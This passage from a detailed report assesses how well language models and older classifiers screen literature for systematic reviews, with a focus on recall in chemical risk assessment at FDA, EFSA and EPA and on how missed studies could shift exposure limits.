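Some of the spread in recall is luck. In Cao and colleagues' preprint, recall ranged from 86.7% to 100% across the ten reviews. A tool that misses two of 15 relevant studies has a recall of 86.7%. If its true recall were 97%, it would miss two or more of 15 about 7% of the time, so there would be a roughly even chance of at least one such result among ten reviews of that size. Luck doesn't explain Grok 4 Fast's poor result in Godhwani and Benrimoh's psychosis review.

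### Use in live reviews

A live review is harder to learn from, because nobody normally reads what the tool discards. *Leveraging AI to Optimize Maintenance of Health Evidence* (Rogers, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the better-documented cases, in which an older kind of classifier was tested for a Canadian database of published reviews of public health programmes. Staff trained DistillerSR's classifier on 43,273 references and tested it on a year of new ones, 72,686 references that they also screened by hand. They then raised the cut-off step by step until the loss of relevant references became unacceptable.

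The chosen cut-off removed 71% of the references and kept 94.8% of those that people had kept after reading the title and abstract. It lost seven reviews that belonged in the database. Rogers and colleagues did not count three of these as errors because they concerned COVID-19, which did not exist when the training data ended in 2018, and they set up a separate search for such topics. They judged the other four marginal because those reviews dealt with patients who already had HIV or diabetes. Both judgements are reasonable for a public database that adds about 500 reviews a year. A chemical regulator would find it harder to excuse a miss on the grounds that the hazard was new, since a newly recognised effect may be what an updated assessment needs to find.

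Staff then used the classifier from November 2020 to 2023. It removed about 70% of 272,253 references and saved an estimated 382 hours. These figures do not measure recall, but staff also screened several complete batches by hand as checks.

Teams have also begun to use LLMs in live reviews. *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure* (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to discard clearly unrelated titles and then sort the remaining abstracts into five levels of relevance. A person checked the titles of records in the second and third levels and read the abstracts in the top two. The paper reports 100% recall and about 84% specificity at each step. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) more cautiously tested GPT-5 on full papers alongside two people, an arrangement in which a mistake by the model need not remove a study.

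### Do the best systems match people?

There is a good case that language models screen as well as pairs of people. At the abstract stage, Cao and colleagues' prompt had a recall of 97.7%, while pairs of volunteers in Gartlehner and colleagues' 2020 trial had 97.5%. The volunteers also kept more than twice as large a share of the irrelevant records. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different reviews, but the model's advantage was larger in tests on the same records. In five of Cao and colleagues' reviews, pairs of experienced researchers kept 90.9% of the relevant studies after screening the abstracts, but only 75.1% after also screening the full papers. The model had higher recall on the full papers in all five. otto-SR outperformed its human pairs by a similar margin.

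The people in those tests applied another team's criteria, so some of their misses may be reasonable disagreements with that team. The model had the same disadvantage, unless its training data included the published reviews. Whether the model is "superhuman" also depends on which people it is compared with. otto-SR's recall is well above that of its human comparators but slightly below that of the volunteer pairs, who kept far more irrelevant records and did not go on to read the papers.

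Poor results in some individual reviews are a reason not to rely on these averages. Grok 4 Fast missed more than half of the included psychosis studies, gpt-5-nano had no safe cut-off for two broad reviews, and otto-SR lost studies in about three of its 12 Cochrane reviews. A regulator assessing one chemical depends on the tool's recall for that chemical, which could be low even if the average over ten medical reviews is high. Chemical assessments are also probably more like the two broad reviews than like reviews of drug trials, because chemical assessments and broad reviews both need facts that abstracts often omit.

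On this evidence, the best systems can match a pair of human reviewers on many medical reviews, particularly those that cover treatments and have clear criteria. But nobody can yet reliably predict which reviews the systems will screen badly. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models* offers a partial solution, which accepts a decision only when ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all agree. It also adds a stop criterion meant to limit automated screening to cases that meet preset performance thresholds.

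Such a check needs at least 59 relevant records to show a recall of 95%. Sanghera and colleagues' 23 Cochrane reviews had a median of nine, and none had more than 31.

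## Test results in toxicology and environmental health

There are fewer tests on chemical literature than on medical literature, and the main ones were either very small or did not measure recall. The most detailed recent test of language models in environmental health concerns city parks rather than chemicals. Fewer than 2% of its records were relevant, which is an important similarity to a chemical search.

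### Five models and eight relevant records

In *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026), researchers at the Norwegian Institute for Water Research tested five models on a 2021 review of urban green space and mental health in low- and middle-income countries. Two people had independently screened all 1,801 records for that review. The researchers drew a random sample of 500 records, of which the human screeners had kept eight (1.6%).

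The researchers adapted an existing prompt and revised it several times after looking at the models' answers. They left out the review's criterion on study design because abstracts often don't state the design. In the final prompt, they told the models to be lenient and to prefer wrong inclusions to wrong exclusions. In August 2025, each model screened every record once, at temperature zero, and gave a decision, an explanation and a confidence rating.

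The table shows the results, and its last row is calculated for a tool that discards everything. AC1 measures agreement and is designed to stay stable when one answer is much more common than the other.

| Model | Relevant records kept, of 8 | Share of all records kept | Accuracy | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 15.6% | 86.0% | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 31.4% | 70.2% | 0.07 | 0.59 |
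| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 13.6% | 87.6% | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 13.6% | 87.6% | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 2.6% | 97.0% | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Discard every record | 0 | 0% | 98.4% | 0 | 0.98 |

Eight relevant records are too few to rank the models by recall. The 95% confidence interval for a perfect score runs from 68% to 100%, and the interval for GPT-4.1 runs from 53% to 98%. The researchers note that Gemini and Mistral met a 95% recall target and GPT-4.1 and Claude did not, but the difference is a single record. Even the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek could be due to chance. They disagreed on five relevant records, and all five would favor the same model by chance about one time in 16. The researchers warn that small changes would materially affect their figures.

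A larger test would have been easy because humans had already screened the other 1,301 records. At the same prevalence, the full set would contain about 29 relevant records, and a model that kept them all would have shown a recall of at least 90%. Cost was probably not the obstacle. WashU's *How artificial intelligence can facilitate the literature review process in wastewater-based epidemiology* reports that GPT models screened abstracts for less than one cent each. At that price, screening the extra records would have cost less than $13 per model.

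DeepSeek scores highest on accuracy and on both agreement statistics, although it missed five of the eight relevant records. The researchers argue that kappa understates agreement when relevant records are rare, and that measures such as AC1 are a better basis for judging it. That may be true of agreement between two careful people, but AC1 is a poor basis for choosing a screening tool, because a tool that discards every record has a higher AC1 than any of the five models and a kappa of zero. The researchers' practical conclusion is sounder than their choice of statistics, since they put recall first and warn that DeepSeek may be unsuitable despite its scores.

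The paper also describes GPT-4.1 as about 49 times more likely to include a study that people had included, which could mislead readers because 49 is an odds ratio. The model kept 87.5% of the relevant records and 12.4% of the irrelevant ones, so it was about seven times more likely to keep a relevant record than an irrelevant one.

The researchers also read the models' explanations for each miss, which are probably more informative for a chemical regulator than the scores. DeepSeek excluded studies of well-being and of emotional responses to green space because it interpreted "mental health" narrowly. It also excluded studies of psychiatric and hospital patients. The prompt was partly responsible for these errors. It omitted the original review's definition of mental health, which included happiness and life satisfaction. It also included the instruction that a study "should focus exclusively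 on this topic", which conflicts with the instruction to be lenient. Similarly, if a chemical screening prompt used the term "liver toxicity" without defining it, a model could exclude an abstract that reports only raised liver enzymes.

Claude missed one study because it wrongly treated Serbia as a high-income country, although Serbia was on the list of eligible countries. GPT-4.1 missed a study from Dhaka that the human reviewers had doubts about and later excluded after reading the full text, so it missed no study that passed full-text screening. The paper states that the two models made the same decisions on all 500 records, but this can't be right, because they missed different studies. A team that kept every record that either model kept would have found all eight studies and had at most 130 records to read.

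The researchers recommend using language models to support human reviewers rather than replace them. They advise people running future validations to develop the prompt on one set of records and test it on another, repeat the runs, and use unpublished reviews where possible. They also want tests to include models with downloadable weights, and they want papers to report the model version, the prompt and how the team accessed the model. Writing a good prompt took them a long time, and they suggest teams count this time when deciding whether a tool is worth using.

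This is good advice, and most of it describes a better test than the one the researchers ran. They revised the prompt on the same 500 records they used for scoring, ran each model once, and used a review that had been public for four years. They acknowledge these limitations. The advice doesn't specify a minimum number of relevant records, which would have helped other validators most.

### A larger test on electric-vehicle charging

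In *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening*, Nykvist, Macura and colleagues (2025) used 11,984 records from a review of the demand for electric-vehicle charging points. The topic is further from toxicology, but the test had many more relevant studies. The published precision figures imply roughly 150, a little over 1% of the records.

A GPT-4 model from November 2023 gave each record a relevance score between 0 and 1. At the default cut-off of 0.5, it kept all of the roughly 150 studies that had passed full-text screening and discarded 55% of the irrelevant records. Its recall on similar records is therefore probably at least 98%. Two GPT-3.5 models from earlier that year could discard only 1,100 and 2,300 records before losing a relevant study, compared with 6,700 for GPT-4.

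The results depended heavily on the cut-off. At 0.8, the GPT-4 model found 96% of the relevant studies and saved 75% of the work, but at 0.9 it found only 49%. The model's scores generally came in steps of 0.1, so raising the cut-off by a single step lost almost half the relevant studies. Nykvist and colleagues say that teams still need a robust way to choose the cut-off in advance.

The human decisions are a weakness because one person screened almost all the records, after a trial in which three people agreed on 88% of 100 abstracts. Nykvist and colleagues also left out reports published outside journals because most had no abstract.

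### FDA's chlorine test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tested language models on a question of chemical safety. *Enhancing Systematic Literature Review with Advanced AI*, a 2024 poster by Li, Wu and colleagues, used 30 abstracts from a benchmark dataset that FDA researchers published in 2023. The dataset sorts abstracts by whether they are relevant to chlorine safety, and half of the 30 were.

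They showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 some labelled examples and then asked about a new abstract in five different ways.

| What the prompt asked | GPT-3.5 recall | GPT-3.5 specificity | GPT-4 recall | GPT-4 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant, or worth reading in full? | 95% | 45% | 95% | 62.5% |
| Is it directly relevant? | 95% | 50% | 90% | 65% |
| Is it related to the risk or safety of chlorine or its products? | 97.5% | 65% | 90% | 65% |
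| Does it report the toxicity of chlorine gas or chlorine-releasing compounds? | 87.5% | 65% | 60% | 85% |
| Does it report the safety of chlorine or chlorine-releasing compounds? | 97.5% | 55% | 80% | 70% |

GPT-4 missed 5% of the relevant abstracts with the broadest question and 40% with the question about toxicity. Asking about "safety" instead of toxicity, and about chlorine instead of chlorine gas, halved the misses. One possible reason is that a question about toxicity seems to exclude studies that found no harm, which regulators also need. GPT-4 was the more capable model, but its recall was never higher than GPT-3.5's on the same prompt, perhaps because it followed narrow questions more strictly.

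Other changes to the prompt had little effect. Giving GPT-3.5 more examples improved its results slightly, and explanations written by human experts helped no more than those written by models. The poster's abstract describes the benefit of examples with explanations as significant, but its results section describes the gain from the explanations as marginal. Li and colleagues also had the models answer 15 questions about each abstract, such as whether it mentioned health effects from chlorine, but the answers to individual questions did not help predict relevance.

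The test is too small to estimate recall for a real search. Recall of 97.5% is impossible with 15 relevant abstracts judged once, so the percentages must combine repeated runs on the same abstracts. The even split between relevant and irrelevant abstracts also inflates precision. In a search with 2% prevalence, GPT-4 with its best prompt would keep about 387 of every 1,000 records, and 19 of those would be relevant, so precision would fall from 72% to about 5%.

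FDA planned to move the best prompts to a copy of Llama 3 on its own computers, because it does not send internal data to public models. It would need to retest them on that model, since the best prompt for GPT-3.5 was not the best for GPT-4.

### EFSA's reviews and its 121-compound trial

EFSA's early work was about how to choose tools. *Review of state‐of‐the‐art AI tools and methods* (Blümmel, Rehn and colleagues, 2023) surveys software for finding and extracting results from new approach methodologies, which are ways of testing chemicals that reduce the use of animals, such as cell tests and computer models. It also proposes a framework for scoring such software on specific tasks. A 2024 follow-up by an overlapping group focused on extracting and combining the data.

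In *Automated extraction of toxicological mechanism of action from PubMed literature* (2026), Molle, Saenen and colleagues at EFSA and Hasselt University used GPT-4o to look for papers on how 121 compounds cause harm in the body. Toxicologists can use this information to group compounds that act in the same way. The program searched PubMed for each compound's name or registry number and retrieved more than 424,000 papers. GPT-4o flagged about 30,250 of them (7%) as possibly describing a mechanism or a harmful effect in people, mammals or birds.

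The whole process took about 60 hours. Molle and colleagues estimate that one person can judge 100 to 120 papers an hour, so the same screening would take that person at least 3,500 hours.

They do not report recall. They developed the prompt on a few compounds by reading the papers the model selected and adjusting the wording until no misleading ones remained. This process can remove irrelevant papers but cannot reveal relevant ones that the model discarded. They also confirmed that the automatic search returned the same papers as a manual PubMed search, which tests the search and not the screening. They mention a comparison with manual screening for several compounds and refer readers to a separate report for the details.

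The model discarded about 394,000 papers, and if 1% of those were relevant, it missed nearly 4,000. A basic check would have taken one person about three hours, which is enough time to read a random 300 of the discarded abstracts at the human speed that Molle and colleagues give. If none were relevant, the false omission rate would be at most about 1%. A tighter limit would require a larger sample, but even 3,000 abstracts would be less than a week's work for one person.

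The filter also let through papers it should have excluded. One paper selected for sodium dichromate is a study of zebrafish, which are neither mammals nor birds. The program extracted quotations from it about nickel and cobalt as well as chromium. Molle and colleagues rely on people to catch such errors before anyone draws a conclusion, which works for papers the model keeps.

The program was least useful for compounds with few papers. It extracted no quotations for 48 of the 121 compounds, partly because it could use only papers that were freely available in full. Molle and colleagues conclude that the method suits well-studied compounds but needs formal validation against human decisions before regulators use it more widely. The paper states that it does not represent EFSA's official position.

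### EPA's use of active learning and generative AI

EPA appears to use screening software more routinely than FDA or EFSA, but has published little about the software's recall. In *AI tools used in EPA's Systematic Review Process*, Watford (2025) told a meeting of federal and state toxicologists that the agency already uses AI to screen literature and extract data. EPA is now investigating whether generative AI performs better than its older tools and can be used for new tasks, such as judging the quality of studies. The summary of the talk includes no results.

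Most of EPA's current experiments concern those later tasks. *Using Machine-Learning to Facilitate Data Extraction for Human Health Chemical Assessments*, the protocol for 1,3-dinitrobenzene, uses active learning for title and abstract screening, but its new work is on Dextr, a program that extracts data from papers for a person to check. EPA has also described a pilot in which models such as Llama 3 draft judgements about study quality, but the evaluation of their performance is still to come. Neither project is designed to measure how many studies the screening software misses.

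EPA also uses machine learning to rank the literature it reviews when it revises national air-quality standards. National Law Review reports that the agency does not classify this as a high-impact use of AI. That classification seems reasonable if people read the whole ranked list, but not if they stop partway down.

The PFAS project is EPA's largest published example of automated screening, and it could have produced a useful estimate of recall. However, Shirke and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,192 unread references that their second classifier selected met the PECO statement, so readers cannot tell how many relevant studies the earlier steps missed and the second classifier recovered. Staff found another 113 references in the bibliographies of relevant papers. The software may have discarded some of these from the original search results, while others may never have appeared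 in the search. Separating the two groups would show whether the search or the screening needed improvement.

Without such figures, the evidence for EPA's tools comes mainly from the keyword-filter check for TBBPA and several other chemicals, and from the 26-review test of SWIFT-Active Screener. Live projects that use SWIFT-Active Screener add little evidence. In *Unequal harvests*, a survey of research on farmers' health, reviewers screened 8,533 of 31,503 records and used the program's own estimate of recall to judge how many relevant studies might remain among the almost 23,000 they left unread.

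### Comparison with the medical tests

Most of these results can't be compared with those from medicine because the tasks, reference standards and prevalence differ. The closest match is between the Norwegian test and the test on 23 Cochrane reviews, which both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make yes-or-no decisions on titles and abstracts without labelled examples. Claude kept seven of eight relevant records in the Norwegian test and 82% of 271 in the Cochrane test. These results are compatible because the Norwegian figure, based on only eight records, is very imprecise.

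The share of records left for people to read differed much more. Claude kept 13.6% of all records in the Norwegian test and 2.0% in the Cochrane test. Relevant records were about seven times as common in the Norwegian sample, but they made up only 1.6% of it, so prevalence explains little of the gap. The lenient prompt may explain some of it, and so may the topic, since green space and mental health are vaguer subjects than a named drug. The test can't separate these two possible causes. The individual models and prompts that Sanghera and colleagues took forward to their full test had precision between 0.4% and 9.6%, so low precision is not limited to environmental topics.

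The electric-vehicle test is comparable with the test of three compact models on medical reviews because both scored each record, used a cut-off that did not depend on the results, and measured recall against full-text decisions. Neither test missed a relevant study. The compact models discarded between 86% and 96% of the irrelevant medical records, while GPT-4 discarded 55% of the irrelevant records on vehicle charging. GPT-4 was the older model, so progress between 2023 and 2025 may explain part of this difference.

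These two comparisons provide no evidence that language models miss more studies in environmental literature than in medicine, but they suggest that reviewers may have to read more irrelevant records. An agency that budgets staff time for a chemical review using workload figures from reviews of drug trials could therefore budget too little.

### Chemicals, disciplines and languages covered

Of the language-model tests described here, only FDA's reports recall for a chemical, and it covers one chemical and at most 15 relevant abstracts. The EFSA trial covers 121 compounds but does not report recall. Older ranking tools have a slightly broader record, because Howard and colleagues tested theirs on bisphenol A, among other topics, and a later patent used two PFAS. The depression project, which used a classifier to find human errors, is also relevant because it screened animal studies, though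 these came from medical research.

Coverage of the disciplines is just as uneven. FDA's test combined all studies of chlorine safety, so it has no separate recall figures for human, animal and cell studies. None of the language-model tests measured recall for studies of workplace exposure or of how a chemical behaves in the environment, both of which EPA screens for. Company reports are another gap, because the PFAS team added them from ECHA's database after the automated filtering and so did not test the software on them.

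All of this work relies mainly on English-language papers. The green-space review excluded papers in other languages, and the PFAS project excluded them at full text. Molle and colleagues suggest adding them later, since a language model can translate as it screens. That could be an advantage over a keyword filter with an English word list, but researchers would have to measure recall on those papers separately.

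The tests also provide little evidence on whether a model would give the same answers twice. Nykvist and colleagues saw very similar results when they repeated a batch of 100 records, but the Norwegian researchers did not repeat their runs. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, a case study that mainly used ChatGPT to derive a safe daily exposure to acetyl tributyl citrate, found that the outputs varied. That task involves more judgement than screening, so the finding only suggests that screening results might vary too. In *Large language models for environmental research*, Li, Guo and Shi (2026) reviewed the wider field and concluded that reliable use still requires clearly defined tasks, rule-based checks and human review.

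EPA already has the data for a much better test. Two people screened the 5,136 PFAS records that reached the final round of abstract screening, and 391 studies eventually met the PECO statement. The agency has published the decisions for download. If a model missed about a dozen of the 391, its recall would still be at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

EPA could also use the set to report results separately for 347 animal studies and 44 human studies. Even if a model kept all 44 human studies, the lower confidence limit on its recall would be only 93%, so EPA would also need human studies of other chemicals. Because the decisions are public, they may be in a recent model's training data. Software had already removed most of the 152,205 search results, so the test would also need a random sample of the removed records.

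## Which studies are missed and whether the conclusion changes

A recall of 95% means that a tool missed one in 20 relevant studies, but it doesn't show which ones. Some relevant studies may be more important than others, but recall counts them all equally. Misses may also not be random, although people who use recall to predict what a tool will miss usually assume they are.

*Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first problem with an invented meta-analysis, a calculation that pools the results of several studies. Pooling all five of its studies gives a risk ratio of 2.65, meaning that the event was 2.65 times as common in the treated group as in the control group. A tool that found only one of the five studies would have a recall of 20%, whichever study it found. The risk ratio would be 2.63 if it found only study A,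 almost the same as the pooled result, but 0.52 if it found only study E, which points the other way, though with a very wide margin of error.

In *Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening*, Gates, Gates and colleagues (2020) trained Abstrackr on the first few hundred human decisions in each of 16 medical reviews, then checked which of the remaining 802 included studies it classed as irrelevant. Abstrackr missed 106 (13%), and it missed some kinds of study much more often than others.

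| Kind of study | Relevant studies | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 483 | 9% |
| Observational studies | 214 | 21% |
| Low risk of bias | 120 | 20% |
| High or unclear risk of bias | 500 | 12% |

The figure for observational studies is more relevant to chemicals. Nobody can ethically run a trial that exposes people to a solvent to see whether it harms them, so nearly all the human evidence is observational. Abstrackr missed more of the sounder studies, perhaps by chance or perhaps because they came from reviews that were harder to screen.

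Models also tend to miss the same studies each time, as the two GPT-5.4 runs on the gaze review did. People's misses can be more scattered. In Gartlehner and colleagues' 2019 test of DistillerAI, where people made most of the final decisions, the five teams made 31 misses, which fell on 23 of the 42 trials. That is about the number of trials that 31 random misses would have fallen on. A second person is therefore more likely to catch a miss than a second run of the same model. Figalová and colleagues compared two sets of human decisions with seven model runs. Seven eligible records were each kept in only one of the nine, always a human set, but the models also found six eligible records that both human sets had missed.

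### Why tools miss relevant studies

The most detailed analysis of causes comes from software engineering, where Mäntylä and colleagues sorted the disagreements between language models and researchers in six reviews. In 45 cases, a model excluded a paper that the researchers kept.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model inferred the wrong topic or misapplied a criterion | 14 |
| It read a term more narrowly than the researchers did | 12 |
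| The abstract left out the necessary information | 10 |
| The topic was not the paper's main focus | 5 |
| The model required every criterion when one was enough | 4 |

Only ten of the 45 came from missing information. In most of the others, the model misread the criteria or the paper, which better instructions might prevent. It is unknown how far these proportions apply to toxicology, where missing information is probably a bigger problem because so many old records have little text.

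The best evidence from chemical literature is in Tsafnat, Glasziou and colleagues (2018), *Automated screening of research studies for systematic reviews using study characteristics*. Their program kept a record if its abstract contained words for both a relevant exposure and a relevant outcome. They tested it on reviews of outdoor air particles and lung cancer, PFOA (one of the PFAS) and fetal growth, and bisphenol A and obesity. It kept 44 of the 45 studies included in the reviews and discarded about 94% of all records.

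The one study the program missed was about PFOA. Its abstract gave the exposure as "PFC", a broader term for perfluorinated compounds, and did not name the outcome. It also referred to "maternal cord blood" instead of pregnant women, the population the program searched for. Tsafnat and colleagues had built the program's word lists by reading the 17 included PFOA studies, including this one.

The 98% recall also excludes records without abstracts, which the researchers removed before the test. These included five of the 16 studies in the bisphenol A review. If those five count as misses, recall falls to 88% overall and 69% for bisphenol A. Abstracts are missing from other test sets too. *SESR-Eval* dropped 5,418 papers, 13.6% of its collection, because no abstract could be found. In the medical reviews in *Feature Engineering and a Proposed Decision-Support System for Systematic Reviewers*,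 between 4% and 24% of records had no abstract, and such records accounted for ten of the 24 confident errors the researchers examined.

The simplest remedy is to have a person check records that have no abstract. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, did this. Of the 1,484 records it retained after abstract screening, 602 had no abstract, so automatically discarding them would have removed about two-fifths of the set.

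An abstract can also describe an outcome without using the expected word. In a review of women's participation in open-source software, Mäntylä and colleagues' models excluded papers about disengagement because the abstracts did not use "participation" or "contribution". Similarly, a toxicology abstract might report smaller litters without mentioning reproductive toxicity.

Null results may be especially easy to miss, though no test described here has measured this. Suppose a paper reports that rats had kidney damage but normal sperm counts. Its abstract would probably mention only the kidneys, so a tool screening for reproductive studies would discard it. In FDA's chlorine test, GPT-4 missed twice as many relevant abstracts when the prompt asked about toxicity as when it asked about safety, which hints at a related problem.

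There is little evidence on old and foreign-language papers. The studies that Abstrackr missed dated from 2006 on average, compared with 2008 for those it found, and Gates and colleagues consider this difference too small to matter in practice. But a comparison within fairly recent medical literature is weak evidence about how Abstrackr would handle a laboratory report from 1978. When Gates and colleagues simulated using Abstrackr alongside two human screeners, one of the missed studies was a Chinese paper on physical activity at work during pregnancy. It had an English abstract, so the language may not have been why it was missed.

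Keyword searches in other fields also miss papers that use unusual names. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, checked its database search against papers already known to be relevant and found that the search had missed about one in seven, many of which did not use the field's standard terms. Although the review tested a search, a keyword filter applied afterwards can miss papers for the same reason.

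Metabolites, the substances the body turns a chemical into, cause a similar difficulty. The body converts some trichloroethylene into trichloroacetic acid, and a study that gives mice the acid may never mention trichloroethylene. With mixtures, a model might exclude a study of six solvents because the chemical under review is only one of them. One of Mäntylä and colleagues' models similarly excluded a paper on software testing because it also covered code generation and bug fixing. The tests described here don't give a miss rate for either problem in chemical screening.

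The best figure for missed mechanistic studies comes from *Screening for in vitro systematic reviews*, which found that human screeners reading titles and abstracts wrongly excluded 14% of the relevant studies of cells and tissues. This is probably because a laboratory paper often reports several experiments, and its abstract describes only some of them. A tool that reads the same abstracts has the same problem.

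Finally, models often apply criteria too literally. In the Norwegian test of green space and mental health, *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* attributes six of the seven misses across all models to narrow readings of a criterion. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* found that models excluded more studies when the criteria were more complex. Relaxing the criteria raised recall to 98%, but the researchers rewrote the prompts after studying the misses, so recall might not improve as much in a new review.

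Screening criteria that contain negatives or alternatives are particularly risky. One of Mäntylä and colleagues' exclusion criteria read "The task studied is not a software development task", and a model often gave a correct explanation but the wrong decision. In the same review, a paper needed to meet only one of two inclusion criteria, but the models sometimes required both. A PECO statement that accepts studies of people or laboratory animals could lead to the same mistake. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend asking about each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary code, though they have not yet measured how much this helps.

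### How misses can tilt an assessment

Random misses leave an assessor with less evidence, while systematic misses can also change which conclusion the evidence supports. Suppose ten animal studies examined the liver, and five found damage. If a tool misses two of the studies that found no damage, its recall is 80%, and the share of studies reporting damage rises from 50% to 63%. If it instead misses two that found damage, its recall is still 80%, but the share falls to 38%.

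| Studies a tool might miss | Likely effect on the assessment | Evidence from chemical literature |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that found no harm | The chemical looks more hazardous | None |
| Studies of metabolites or mixtures | The chemical looks safer if these studies found harm | None |
| Records with an unusual chemical name or an unnamed outcome | Depends on the results | One PFOA study |
| Records without an abstract | Depends on the results, but old company reports suffer most | Five bisphenol A studies left out of a test |
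| Observational studies of people | The assessment relies more on animals | None; measured in medicine |
| Mechanistic studies | It is harder to judge whether an effect in animals applies to people | None; measured for human screeners in laboratory research |

Which study a tool misses matters more for the exposure limit than for the overall weight of evidence. Assessors often base a limit on the suitable study that found harm at the lowest dose, so the limit will usually rise if the tool discards that study and stay the same if it discards one that found harm only at higher doses. The main exception is a study that fills a gap in the evidence, because without it the assessor may add an uncertainty factor and set a stricter limit than necessary.

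### When people defer to the tool

Having a person check the tool's decisions helps only if that person is willing to disagree with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

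The effect may not be the same size in literature screening, which is a different task from reading X-rays. A good screening tool would also make a smaller share of errors, so people would rarely find a mistake and might check its work less carefully. The people in Gartlehner and colleagues' test did not defer to DistillerAI when settling disagreements, but that tool performed so poorly that its errors may have been obvious.

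A ranking can influence reviewers even if the tool never states a decision. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* reports concern that a record's position in the list affects whether reviewers include it. A reviewer who has just read 200 irrelevant abstracts, and knows that the tool ranked the next one even lower, may only glance at it. In live screening, the team can reduce this risk by having the second reviewer read the records in random order.

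### Re-running medical reviews without the missed studies

Medical researchers have tested whether missed studies matter by removing studies from finished meta-analyses and recalculating the results. When Kusa and colleagues removed one random publication from each of a set of Cochrane reviews of treatments, average recall fell to 92% and the results stayed the same for 95% of outcomes. When they removed five publications per review, recall fell to 63% and the results stayed the same for 76% of outcomes. These figures are less reassuring than they sound, because a review usually reports many outcomes and each paper contributes to only some of them. The removals were also random, unlike a tool's misses.

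*Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* simulated ranked screening in 48 reviews with 400 meta-analyses. With a combination of stopping rules, average recall for the largest meta-analysis in each review was 70%, but the average error was only 1.3%. According to the study, a reliable average depends more on having enough studies than on finding a large share of the relevant ones, provided the tool does not favour studies with particular results. In these reviews, ranked screening caused no more error than screening the same number of relevant studies in random order.

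In the same simulations, a single study could change the estimate more when the meta-analysis was small. Adding the last study moved the estimate by no more than two percentage points in meta-analyses with at least 20 studies, but by up to 16 points in those with at least five.

Gates and colleagues ran a more realistic test by removing studies that a tool had actually missed. In their simulation of Abstrackr with two human screeners, the missed studies affected meta-analyses in only one review, which was about antipsychotic drugs. One missed trial appeared in eight of the review's 49 main comparisons. Removing that trial made one result lose statistical significance. The estimated reduction in compulsive behaviour among autistic children shrank from 1.53 points to 1.17.

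A more important miss was a large study linking newer antipsychotics to type 2 diabetes in young patients, which was the review's only evidence on that harm. Gates and colleagues reasonably conclude that missing these studies would not have changed the main findings on effectiveness. But a chemical assessor is looking for harms, and without this study the review would have had nothing to report on diabetes.

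Two newer reviews also found consequential studies after repeating the screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* first screened 1,743 records with a fixed set of rules, then compared the results with a second procedure. Checking the 250 disagreements recovered three eligible studies, two of which were among the more consequential in the review. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that when otto-SR redid 12 Cochrane reviews, results became statistically significant in two and lost significance in one. Some of the added studies may have been newer than the original reviews, so human misses may not explain all three changes. Still, relying on people alone can also change a review's conclusion.

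### When a limit rests on one study

Most of this reassurance comes from averaging. If screening misses one of 20 trials in a meta-analysis, the other 19 reduce the resulting error. A chemical limit often lacks this protection because the assessor takes the point of departure from a single study.

Suppose an assessment depends on ten critical studies, each supporting a different limit. If recall is 95% and misses are random and independent, the chance of keeping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of missing at least one is about 40%.

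| Recall | One critical study | Five critical studies | Ten critical studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 97% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% |

*Chance of losing at least one critical study*

To keep the chance of missing any of ten critical studies below 5%, recall would have to be about 99.5%. A pair of human screeners with the 97.5% recall measured in the volunteer trial would have a 22% chance of missing at least one, so people don't meet that standard either.

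The calculation's assumptions may be wrong, so it could overestimate or underestimate the chance of missing a critical study. Critical studies may be easier to recognise than most, since a well-designed guideline test tends to name the chemical, the dose and the effect, and the chance of missing one would then be lower. But three of the five studies behind the draft for 1,1,2-trichloroethane are reports from one contract laboratory. If a tool handled such reports badly, it could miss all three, and the draft would then lose every non-cancer inhalation value. If the tool's recall for old reports were only 80%, it would miss at least one of five such reports about two-thirds of the time.

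### Missed studies that turn up anyway

Studies missed in screening can still be found in other ways. *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening*, which covers many of the same reviews as Gates and colleagues, searched the reference lists of the included papers for 17 studies that Abstrackr and the human reviewers working with it had missed. It found ten of them, including all three from the antipsychotics review, so the diabetes study would probably have been found anyway. The researchers speculate that a careful team would eventually find any large, well-conducted study that could change a review's findings.

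This argument is fairly strong for established chemicals. The US National Cancer Institute's 1978 mouse study of 1,1,2-trichloroethane is hard to overlook because it is a standard reference on the chemical. Assessors also start from earlier assessments, know the main laboratories, and receive studies from manufacturers and through public comment.

Searching reference lists works much less well for new or obscure studies. A paper published last month appears in no reference list. Authors also tend to cite striking results more than null ones, so the search could reinforce a bias towards finding harm. It apparently failed to recover the Chinese paper on work during pregnancy, since that paper's review was the only one of six that did not improve. Assessors may therefore miss a new study that found harm at a lower dose, even if they recover the studies they already know.

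### Testing whether the misses matter

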